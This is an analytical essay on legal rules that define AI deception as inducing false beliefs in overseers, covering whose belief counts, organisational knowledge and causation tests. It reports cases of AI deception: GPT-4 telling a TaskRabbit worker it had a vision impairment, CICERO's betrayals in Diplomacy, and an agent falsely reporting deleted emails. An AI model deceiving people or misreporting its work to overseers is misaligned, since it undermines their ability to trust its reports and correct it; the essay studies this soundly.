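# Causation and the overseer's own role in rules that define AI deception by induced false belief

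## What a belief-induction rule says and what it leaves open

Under a belief-induction rule, an AI system's output is deceptive if it causes an overseer to hold a false belief, whether or not the system meant to mislead. The overseer is whoever has the job of checking the system, such as a developer's safety team, an outside evaluator, a regulator or monitoring software. Such rules appear in proposals for international limits on AI, and researchers have defined AI deception in similar terms. To apply one, a tribunal (a court, an arbitral panel, a regulator or a treaty commission) would need to know whose belief counts, what it takes for an output to cause a belief, and what follows if the overseer misread the output or ignored evidence it already had. Courts have faced similar questions in cases on deceit, advertising and securities, but most of that case law comes from fields where the claimant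 must also prove that the speaker was dishonest, which a belief-induction rule does not require.

### Red lines and the Beijing wording

Such a rule usually appears in a list of AI "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, defines these as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous or unethical to permit. Some red lines restrict what people may use a system for, such as mass surveillance, even if the system could do it. Others restrict the system's own behaviour, so it must be designed never to do the forbidden thing, even when a user tells it to. Misleading an overseer falls into this second group, for which the scheme is preventive. The developer has to show before deployment that the system will stay within the line, because fines after the event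 cannot reverse a loss of control. Similarly, a nuclear operator has to show a very low probability of failure before starting a reactor.

All of this depends on a definition precise enough to test. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Power-seeking is harder, because a system may gather computing power for a harmless task. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a general trade-off, in which more concrete thresholds reflect the underlying risk less closely. A deception threshold has the opposite problem, because misleading a regulator is very close to the harm that drafters fear but very hard to measure with a test score.

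The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which launched with more than 200 prominent signatories, nonetheless urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. In late November 2026, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks, this time within a year.

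The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) included a red line on deception in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement came out of the second IDAIS meeting, which the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted in March 2024. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Four of the statement's five lines cover replication or self-improvement without human approval, undue power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage. The deception line rules out any system that is "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely it is to cross one of the other four lines, or whether it could.

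That sentence contains nothing about intent. It also covers a narrow range of subjects, so a false belief about a system's running costs would not count. Part of it is a matter of degree, since an inspector can misunderstand a *likelihood* by putting it at one in a thousand when it is one in fifty, even if nobody said anything outright false.

The harder problem for a tribunal lies in "able to" and "consistently". Both describe a disposition, meaning what the system would do over many occasions, whether or not it has done it yet. That suits a test before deployment, which is what the signatories had in mind: they put the onus on developers to show, by rigorous evaluation, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. A developer could run the same reporting task many times with different reviewers and count how often the reviewers come away wrong.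 (The statement gives no rate, so it is unclear whether three times in ten would be "consistent".)

A breach case usually starts with one report, one approval and one claim that turned out to be untrue. This shows that the system could mislead one inspector on one day, but not that it can do so consistently. A system may also have the forbidden ability without ever having used it. A tribunal with only one episode to consider would therefore need more evidence about the system, such as repeat runs or earlier reports, or a differently worded rule.

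Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that existing prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement begins only after harm occurs. A legislature that borrowed the Beijing line would probably be somewhat inclined to rewrite it as a rule about episodes, which would make the questions about belief and causation acute.

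### Why drafters look at the effect and not the intent

A rule that leaves out intent departs from the standard philosophical account of deception. On that account, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) presents it, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief, so someone who misleads by accident has not deceived anyone.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception by behaviour, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They thought it controversial whether AI systems have beliefs, desires or even goals, and they did not want the response to a practical danger to wait for philosophers to settle the question. A system that regularly leads people to believe false things does the same damage whether or not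 it has a mind.

Park and colleagues' definition still excludes accidental false beliefs. One of their main examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that England's false belief fitted a pattern across the games, and that the pattern arose because CICERO was trained to win. The definition therefore keeps some notion of purpose, though it doesn't require intent. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output, which is a separate question from why a reader believed it.

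*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) goes further, defining deceptive behaviour as any behaviour that "reliably" misleads other parties. It lists an inaccurate learned model of the world as one possible source. A system that is sincerely wrong (if sincerity means anything for an AI system) can therefore be deceptive, as long as it is reliably wrong and people believe it.

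*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers treat a model's written-out reasoning as a proxy for its intentions, but that it remains uncertain whether such reasoning amounts to genuine intention. A definition based on effects also lets investigators detect deception without first settling that question.

These are good reasons, but they don't make the choice inevitable, because intent can also be defined by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises one such definition by Ward and colleagues. Roughly, an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is to imagine that the outcome was guaranteed under either policy. Suppose a system sends inspectors a reassuring report when it could have sent a frank one, and imagine that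 either report would have reassured them. If the frank report would then have served the system just as well, reassurance was the reason for its choice, and it misled them intentionally. If it would still have sent the reassuring report, the false belief was a side effect.

This test requires no view on consciousness, but it does require a finding about what the system would have chosen in circumstances that never arose. A laboratory with access to the model might be able to establish that by experiment. A tribunal reviewing one report from a model that its developer has since retired might not. A drafter can avoid this inquiry by leaving intent out of the rule, but the rule will then also cover honest mistakes.

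### A formal version

Chen and colleagues also give the most exact statement of the effect-based approach. They take it from the study of animal signals, where biologists speak of deception without supposing that the animal has any intention to mislead. A signaler sends a signal *Y*. A receiver forms a belief *X* about the state of things and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if:

1. *A* brings the signaler an actual or potential gain;
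2. *A* is a rational response for a receiver who believes *X*, allowing for ordinary limits on rationality;
3. *X* is out of line with what the signaler believes.

The receiver can be a person, an evaluation system or another AI system. The gain can be indirect or long-term, so approval for deployment would presumably qualify.

The condition on belief is odd because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, not with the facts. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that *X* need not be false. Suppose a system has copied itself to another server, but because of a logging error its information is that the copy failed. It tells an inspector that no copy exists, and the inspector believes it. The inspector's belief is false but matches the system's information, so the output is not deceptive under this rule. If instead the copy failed and the system's information is that it succeeded,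 the same report gives the inspector a true belief, yet the belief condition holds.

Chen and colleagues do not keep to this comparison throughout. Their summary refers to false beliefs, and they describe sustained deception, which builds up over many exchanges, as belief that keeps diverging from the ground truth. The two readings require different evidence. A tribunal needs a server log to compare the induced belief with the facts, but to compare it with the signaler's belief, it must determine what the system believed, which is uncomfortably close to the inquiry into intention that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

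They also exclude isolated errors. An invented reference that happens to impress the user is a hallucination. It becomes deception when the falsehood grows more likely as its payoff rises, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Here again, the definition fits a series of outputs better than a single one.

### The bare rule and an invented case

Without the requirements of benefit, pattern and purpose, what remains is short:

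> Output *O* is deceptive if *O* causes overseer *S* to believe *p*, and *p* is false.

This version judges beliefs against the facts and applies to a single episode. It does not define *S*, "believe" or "causes". An invented case shows how much depends on how they are defined.

A four-person inspection panel must decide whether to approve a developer's new AI system. The system writes the report on its own safety tests. The headline reads "no successful self-copying in 200 trials". According to an appendix, 40 of those trials stopped early and never received a score. The chair reads only the headline and believes that all 200 trials ran to completion. The second member reads the appendix and knows that they did not. The third member doubts the figures but signs the approval. The fourth member follows the chair. A software monitor that checks incoming reports marks this one "complete".

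Let *p* be the proposition that all 200 trials ran to completion, which is false. The headline does not quite assert *p*, but a hurried reader could easily think it does. A representation, meaning words or conduct that convey a claim to someone, can be implied as well as stated.

*S* can be read in three ways. If *S* can be any one overseer, the chair's false belief is enough to make the output deceptive. If *S* means every overseer, the output is not deceptive, because the second member knows the truth. If *S* is the panel as a body, someone has to define what a panel believes when one member knows the truth, another is unsure and two are wrong. The Beijing wording, "designers or regulators", does not settle which reading applies, and it is doubtful that it covers a software monitor at all.

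"Believe" is hard to apply even where the identity of the overseer is clear. Park and colleagues call the false beliefs that AI systems cause "easily observed", but in this case only one of them is easy to observe. The third member signed, but a signature shows acceptance, which is acting as though a claim is true, and people often accept things they half doubt. The monitor's "complete" is also at best a kind of acceptance, and it may mean only that the file had the right number of pages. A tribunal could treat acceptance as good enough, or presume belief unless the developer disproves it, but either would add to the rule.

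A rule can avoid the problem by leaving out the overseer's belief as well. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as usage limits and corrupted files, and had another model check each agent's report against the record of what the agent had seen and done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. That report could be judged without asking what a user believed. But Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive only if it misleads *materially*, on a point that matters to its audience, and they do not count limitations that the agent discloses. The bare rule has no such threshold or exception. An auditor following the *AgentDecept* protocol might well pass the panel's report because of the appendix, even though the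 chair came away with a false belief.

The rule also leaves open what "causes" means. The headline is a but-for cause of the chair's belief, because without it the chair would not have thought that all 200 trials had finished. The chair's decision to stop reading is also a but-for cause. The fourth member's belief, if there is one, came through the chair, and the report may be no more than a contributing cause of it, alongside the fourth member's habit of deference. Lawyers would also want to trace reliance, the link from the representation to the belief and from the belief to the signature. For the third member, that chain may break in the middle.

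The chair also had the appendix, and a careful inspector who saw a round number in a headline would normally have checked the appendix. The chair therefore arguably had what lawyers call notice, meaning information that should prompt a careful person to look further. A drafter could make notice a defence, or could disregard the chair and ask what a competent inspector would have understood from the whole document. Under the rule as written, the chair's carelessness makes no difference unless a tribunal interprets "causes" to take it into account.

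## Whose belief counts

In early 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker something false while its testers watched. OpenAI had given an outside evaluator, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), early access to the model to check whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

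If anyone's false belief counts, this output was deceptive, provided the worker believed the reply. If only an overseer's belief counts, it was not deceptive, because ARC's staff knew they were running a language model and could read its plan to invent an excuse. The CAPTCHA is another candidate for the deceived party, since it is an automated check meant to keep programs out. If the worker went on to solve it, the website let in a program as though it were a person.

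### How existing texts choose

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is one of the widest rules on whose belief counts. Article 5 bans certain deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The person affected can be anyone, including the TaskRabbit worker, although it is hard to see what significant harm the worker suffered. The functional definition that Chen and colleagues borrowed from animal signalling is wider still, because the receiver can be another AI system.

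The Beijing statement from IDAIS protects only "designers or regulators". ARC was neither, so a system that fooled ARC and nobody else would not have broken the rule as literally worded. A tribunal could read "designers" broadly enough to include an evaluator invited by the developer. It would probably have to read the word broadly anyway to cover a developer's safety team, because the people who check a model are often not the people who built it.

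The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers only deception aimed at a model's own developer. Under the bill, one kind of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

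The clause requires the developer to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. It is not a prohibition or a belief-induction rule. The words "to subvert" reintroduce something close to a purpose requirement, but nobody has to have believed anything. A developer that saw through the technique at once would still have to report it if the attempt showed the required level of risk.

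New York's amended RAISE Act contains the same clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor of Illinois signed that bill on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states require reports within 72 hours.

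None of these clauses covers a system that misleads a state inspector while its developer knows the truth. SB 53 separately forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whoever the audience is, but it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a system writes a misleading safety report and the developer, with good reason to trust it, passes it to the state, the developer has a defence, and the inspector's false belief is not an element of any violation. In California the state mainly receives reports about deception, although the Beijing signatories saw regulators as possible victims of it.

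Even when a clause names a single overseer, such as the frontier developer, a tribunal must still decide what that overseer believed, because a frontier developer is normally a company. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include corporations, associations and committees, but it contains no test for what a committee believes.

### What an organisation believes

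One approach is to find the official responsible for the decision and treat that person's belief as the organisation's. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, did this in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling their employer's board. The law required the employer to disclose the stake as soon as it knew about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann held that the employer knew when the manager with authority to buy the shares knew, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by having an inattentive board. On his approach, a court decides whose knowledge counts by looking at the purpose of the particular rule.

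That reasoning does not depend on anyone's dishonesty, so it applies well here too. A belief-induction rule is meant to prevent bad decisions about dangerous systems, which suggests that the belief that counts is that of whoever has the power to approve or stop one. A developer can also find out in advance who that is. But senior officials often sign on their staff's advice and have no view of their own about the details. The person who holds the false belief may then be an analyst two levels down, and the tribunal has to decide whether the official adopted it.

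A second approach pools what everyone in the organisation knows. Its best-known authority is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* (1987). American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. According to Quimbee's brief of the case, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that on 31 occasions by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others about the reporting requirement. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, and the jury convicted.

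The appeal court upheld that instruction, reasoning that companies divide their operations into compartments and should not escape a duty because the employee who knew one relevant fact never spoke to the employee who knew another. The government still had to prove separately that the bank's failure to report was wilful.

This reason does not apply to a belief-induction rule. Pooling worked against the bank, which might have profited from keeping its staff ignorant of each other's work, but here the organisation whose knowledge is pooled is the overseer, and someone else is accused. If one junior inspector in a large agency has read the right page, pooling treats the whole agency as knowing the truth, and the developer of the misleading system escapes liability. The instruction also covers only knowledge, with no guidance on how to combine one employee's knowledge with another's mistake.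 Simply adding them would leave the agency believing both that the trials finished and that they did not.

The size of the organisation matters too. Suppose a misleading report has a 90% chance of fooling each reader, and 50 people read it independently. The chance that it fools all of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so under a pooling rule a large agency is almost impossible to deceive. A rule that counts any one employee's false belief is too easily met in a large agency. If each of the 50 has a 2% chance of misreading an accurate report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Neither figure is realistic, because colleagues talk to each other, but they suggest that neither rule should apply to a large regulator without some limit.

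The remaining approach, and seemingly the natural one for a panel, is to count votes. It runs into the discursive dilemma, which Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose the three members of a board, Alma, Boris and Carla, agree that a set of tests shows a system to be safe if and only if the tests ran to completion and were hard enough to expose the danger.

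| | Did the tests finish? | Were they hard enough? | Do they show the system is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board votes two to one for each premise and two to one against the conclusion that follows from them. The majority's positions are therefore inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent.

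Suppose that the tests were hard enough but some of them stopped early, so they do not show that the system is safe. If the board votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, it wrongly finds that the tests show safety, although Alma is the only member who thinks so. If it votes directly on the conclusion, it correctly finds that they do not, although two of the three members falsely believe that all the tests finished. The report and the members' opinions are the same in both cases, so whether the report misled the board about safety depends on the voting procedure.

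List and Pettit proved that better voting rules cannot fully remove the problem. Suppose a procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, weight members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that proposition. When the propositions are linked as they are here, no such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A drafter can still specify which vote counts, and it would be sensible to do so before any dispute arises, since each side would otherwise argue for the procedure that favours it.

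### One office inside the FAA

In the Boeing 737 MAX prosecutions, one office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had allegedly been deceived, while staff in another part of the agency knew the truth. The FAA decides whether a new version of an airliner is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. Separate groups with different personnel make these decisions, as the U.S. Department of Justice set out in its indictment of Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) makes the training decision.

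The dispute concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 Boeing widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* announced the charge that the pilot, Mark Forkner, had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG). Prosecutors alleged that he learned of the change and did not tell the group, which then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. The software was tied to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

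Other FAA staff did know about the wider scope of MCAS. In a deferred prosecution agreement signed in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the AEG. The agreement also records that other Boeing employees had disclosed the wider scope to the FAA personnel who assessed airworthiness. The Justice Department treated that disclosure as one reason not to impose an outside compliance monitor on Boeing, but not as a reason to drop the charge. Forkner's lawyers gave the point more weight. Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), their set of slides about the case, states simply that the FAA "knew".

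The department was in effect applying the responsible-official approach. The AEG decided on training, so the AEG's belief was what mattered. If the department had pooled the knowledge of the whole FAA, its case would have been much harder to make, because the agency as a whole had the information. The responsible-official approach seems clearly better here, because the airworthiness engineers' knowledge could not affect pilot training as long as it stayed with them.

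Neither case produced a ruling on the point. The court dismissed two of the six counts against Forkner before trial, and a jury found him not guilty on the other four in March 2022, as FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing pilot found not guilty of defrauding US government* reported. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, the jurors apparently accepted his defence that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. That defence concerned Forkner's state of mind. It would fail under a belief-induction rule, because the AEG would have held the same false belief whether or not he knew about the change.

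Boeing never stood trial. The reporter David Shepardson put the cost of its 2021 deal with the Justice Department at $2.5 billion. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The department then reached a new agreement with Boeing that involved no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request in November 2025.

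### Machines as overseers

Software does much of the routine checking of AI systems, so a rule that covers only human beliefs would miss many of the outputs that matter. The traditional English view was that nobody can deceive a machine. In *Re London and Globe Finance* (1903), Mr Justice Buckley described deceiving as using falsehood to induce a state of mind. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reasoned from this in its report *Fraud* (2002) that a machine has no mind, so it cannot believe a proposition and cannot be deceived. Someone who entered false details on a fully automated website might therefore escape a charge that required deception.

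Legislatures found different ways round this. In German law, ordinary fraud requires that a person be led into error. In 1986 Germany added computer fraud to its criminal code as section 263a, which requires instead that the offender influence the result of a data-processing operation, for instance by using incorrect or incomplete data. The offender must still intend an unlawful gain and must cause someone else a financial loss. In cases of unauthorised data use, German courts also keep a link to ordinary fraud by considering whether the same conduct would have deceived a human clerk who checked only what the computer checks.

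Britain's Fraud Act 2006 removed the victim's belief from the offence. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss, even if it fools nobody. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. Parliament could drop the belief requirement because it kept the dishonesty requirement. A belief-induction rule requires belief but not dishonesty, so it cannot simply drop belief as the Act did. Without either requirement, the rule would cover every false entry that a system makes, including one that no person or program ever acts on.

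German drafting is a closer model because it still requires an effect on the machine. English civil law is similar. In *Renault UK Ltd v Fleetpro Technical Services Ltd* (2007), the defendants used a discount scheme meant for members of an airline pilots' union to order cars for non-members. Renault processed the orders by computer. The judge held that a person can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine if the machine is set up to process the false information differently from how it would have processed the correct information.

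The Privy Council's *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 6 others* (2025), an appeal about a bank manager's fraud on a wealthy client, repeats that test in paragraph 136. Lord Leggatt added that such cases must be increasingly common. An investigator can often run the test by giving the monitor the correct figures and checking whether its output changes.

The judgment attributes the belief to the person or company relying on the computer, not to the computer. The Privy Council explained that a claimant in deceit must hold a false belief and act on it. Where a computer responds automatically to false input, the claimant can meet that requirement by showing that they assumed the information the computer received was true and acted on that assumption.

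This division is useful for AI oversight. A safety team that never opens the files its monitor has cleared presumably assumes they are accurate. When a false entry gets a file cleared, a tribunal can find that the team held a false belief without deciding whether software has beliefs. The approach works less well when one AI system checks another and no human ever looks at the results, because it is hard to identify anyone who assumes anything about a particular file.

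The reason for the Renault test mostly still applies without an intent requirement, because it concerns how the machine is configured, not what the sender was thinking. Removing the requirement does make the test cover more cases, however. Suppose a counting error leads an AI system to record 200 finished trials when there were 160, and its monitor would have flagged the lower number. The test would be met even though the error was innocent. A human inspector who relied on the same figure would also have a false belief, so a drafter who accepts that result for people has little reason to reject it for monitors.

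### Acceptance

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues took a different route in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which also contains the behavioural test of intention described earlier. They wanted a definition of belief that would work for people and programs alike, so they used acceptance, which they read off from what an agent does. Put simply, an agent believes *p* if it meets two conditions:

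1. it acts as it would if it had observed that *p* was true;
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that *p* was false.

The second condition is needed because many actions do not depend on *p*. An inspector who goes to lunch at noon acts as they would if the trials had finished, but they would also have gone if the trials had failed. Ward and colleagues accept that in such a case behaviour does not reveal what the agent believes about *p*.

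For a machine monitor, the second condition is very close to the Renault test, since both depend on what the monitor would have done if given the truth. For people, acceptance doesn't require inner conviction, so an inspector with private doubts counts as believing a claim if their decision depends on it. This makes belief easier to prove but leaves a gap. A negligent inspector who approves everything would have acted the same way whatever the facts were, so they accept nothing and, under this definition, no system could deceive them.

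### The panel under each rule

The invented inspection panel had four members, and the proposition was that all 200 trials ran to completion, when 40 had stopped early. The further assumptions are that the panel belongs to a regulator, the chair has the legal power to approve the system, and the fourth member really shares the chair's belief.

| Rule | Fact that decides it | Is the report deceptive? |
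|---|---|---|
| Anyone's false belief | The chair thinks that all the trials finished | Yes |
| Responsible official | The chair has the power to approve | Yes |
| Pooled knowledge | The second member read the appendix | No |
| Majority of all four members | Only two believe the proposition | No |
| Majority of members with a settled view | Two believe it and one does not | Yes |
| SB 53's clause | The panel is not the developer | Outside the clause |
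| Renault test for the monitor | What the monitor checks | Depends on its settings |
| Acceptance by the chair | Whether the truth would have changed the chair's decision | Yes, if it would have |

Small changes to how the panel is set up would alter some of these results. Suppose the regulator's rules made the second member responsible for test data and required the chair to accept that member's findings. The responsible official would then know the truth, so the report would not be deceptive, even though the chair would be just as mistaken as before. A developer could reasonably want to know about such an arrangement before submitting anything.

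The monitor marked the report "complete". If the monitor only counts pages, it would have given the same mark to a report whose headline disclosed the 40 unfinished trials, so the report did not mislead it about them. If it compares the number of scored trials with the number planned, and the system had entered 200 for both, the correct number of scored trials would have produced a warning. That would satisfy the Renault test, and any official who relied on the "complete" mark may have held a false belief without reading the report.

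Acceptance matters most for the third member, who doubted the figures but signed. If that member would have refused to sign after seeing the appendix, the signature meets both conditions and the doubts are irrelevant. If the member wanted to get home and would have signed anyway, there was no acceptance. The fourth member is harder to classify, because someone who follows the chair in everything might have kept quiet even after learning about the unfinished trials. In that case, the fourth member's vote is evidence only of a belief about the chair, not about the trials.

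## When an output counts as the cause of a false belief

An inspector's false belief about a safety report raises the questions of what made the system write the report and what made the inspector believe it. Only the second question matters under a belief-induction rule. Shkolnikov, writing in September 2026, shows how different the answers can be, using an imaginary system that decides by flipping two coins. One coin determines whether the system trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits the trade to its user.

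With fair coins, the system trades and then fails to admit it in a quarter of its runs. Nothing in the system selects that combination because of what the user will think. Weighting the coins would make it more common without making it intentional. Shkolnikov therefore considers it a mistake to call the system deceitful. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an output that misrepresents what the system knows, together with an intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective.

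Under the bare rule, it is correct to call Shkolnikov's quarter of the runs deceptive, because a user who takes the missing admission to mean that no trade happened has a false belief that the output caused. The rule also covers another quarter, in which the system makes no trade but admits to one and the user believes it. With a trusting user, half the outputs are therefore deceptive. A user who knew about the coins would have no reason to believe any of the reports, so the same system might not deceive that user at all.

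Real language models also usually pick each next word partly at random, using scores for the possible words, so a model can strongly favour the true answer and still produce a false one. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of treating such an output as the model's preference. Whether the model favoured the false answer or picked it by chance matters to a developer trying to fix the model, but the answer has the same effect on an inspector either way.

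Some rules do depend on why a machine behaved as it did. European emissions law bans "defeat devices" in cars, which the High Court defined in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). A defeat device must sense some feature of the official test, and must operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during the test than on the road. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough, and most of the claimants' allegations failed. The court said a broader definition would have covered more devices, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Under the court's definition, a car whose test results happen to understate its emissions on the road has no defeat device, but a belief-induction rule could count it as deceptive if a regulator believed the results.

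### But-for, contributing and sole causes

A tribunal could require the output to be the sole cause of the belief, a but-for cause, or only a contributing cause. The sole-cause test is close to useless because a reader's trust in the system always helps produce the belief.

English law rejected that test for deceit in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), which the Privy Council discussed in its 2025 judgment on the Credit Suisse fraud. Edgington lent money to a company after its directors stated in a prospectus that the money would develop the business, although they knew it would go towards pressing debts. Edgington also assumed, through his own mistake, that the company's property secured the loan, and he admitted that he would not have lent the money otherwise. The directors argued that his mistake was therefore the real cause. The Court of Appeal held that the misstatement only had to be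 one of the causes of his decision to lend.

That does not settle whether to use the but-for test or the contributing-cause test. Edgington's mistake was a but-for cause of the loan, and the misstatement may have been one too. The two tests give different results when either cause would have been enough without the other.

Suppose that on Monday the developer's head of safety emails the chair of the inspection panel to say that all 200 trials ran to completion. On Tuesday the system's report arrives and explicitly makes the same claim. The claim is false, and by Tuesday evening the chair believes it. Either message alone would have convinced the chair, so under a but-for test neither caused the belief, although the chair would not have held it if both had been missing. A developer could therefore protect its system from the rule by making the same false claims before the system does.

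The result under each test depends on how the chair came to the belief:

| What happened | But-for cause? | Contributing cause? | Sole cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email convinced the chair, who never opened the report | No | No | No |
| The email convinced the chair, who read the report and became surer | No | Arguable | No |
| The chair read both together, and either would have been enough | No | Yes | No |
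| The chair doubted the email until the report agreed with it | Yes | Yes | No |

Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) gives a more exact version of the contributing-cause test. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result. When the chair reads both documents together, one such set consists of the report, the chair's trust in the system and the absence of contrary evidence. Without the report, the rest of that set would not produce the belief, so the report is a cause. By the same reasoning, the email is also a cause.

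Wright's test is less helpful when the email had already convinced the chair on Monday, because a tribunal would first have to decide whether the chair's belief on Tuesday was a new result or a continuation of Monday's belief.

The email's origin also matters. If the head of safety copied the claim from an earlier message by the same system, the system is the source of both the report and the email's claim. Removing Tuesday's report would not change the belief, but removing all the system's outputs would prevent it. A rule about one output, such as the bare rule, does not cover this case unless the tribunal can treat the earlier message as the deceptive one.

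### Compared with what?

To apply the but-for test, a tribunal has to decide what would have replaced the output. The contributing-cause test needs a comparison too, since an output plays a real part in a belief only if something would have been different without it. The tribunal could compare the output with at least three alternatives: a report that omits the point, no report at all, and a truthful report.

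Suppose an inspector counts as believing a claim once they are at least 80% confident in it. The claim is again that all 200 trials finished.

| What the inspector receives | Confidence in the claim | Difference from the actual report |
|---|---|---|
| The actual report | 95% | none |
| A report that is silent about how many trials finished | 85% | 10 points |
| No report | 30% | 65 points |
| A truthful report, with the 40 unfinished trials in the headline | 2% | 93 points |

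The inspector knew that the developer had planned 200 trials, so if the report had left out how many were run, the inspector would have assumed that all of them were. The actual report is therefore not a but-for cause of the belief when compared with a report that leaves out the number. It is a but-for cause when compared with a truthful report, or with no report at all, because a missing report would have made the inspector suspicious.

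The silence baseline favours the developer when inspectors are already optimistic, because a false report then adds less to what they believe. The no-report baseline depends heavily on the regulator's own procedures, such as whether a missing document automatically stops an approval.

A truthful report may seem the obvious comparison, since the inspector should have received one. In *Deceit in the UKPC* (2025), the barrister Matthew Hoyle describes a version of this comparison in the English debate about deceit. He contrasts conscious thought about a false statement with cases where claimants would have acted differently "had they been told the truth". The Renault test for machines also compares what happened with what the machine would have done with correct information.

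But a truthful report would also have corrected any false belief the inspector already held. With a truthful report as the baseline, a report that left out the number of trials would be a but-for cause of the inspector's 85% confidence, even though that confidence came from the inspector's own assumption. This baseline therefore treats failing to correct a belief as causing it. That seems reasonable if the developer had a legal duty to report the number of trials, but much less so if nobody had asked for it.

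A truthful report can also be written in more than one way. The invented panel's document disclosed the unfinished trials in an appendix. If a tribunal compared it with a report that disclosed them in the headline, the tribunal would in effect be setting a standard for how prominent a disclosure must be, and would have to justify that standard separately.

### Creating a belief, strengthening it and leaving it alone

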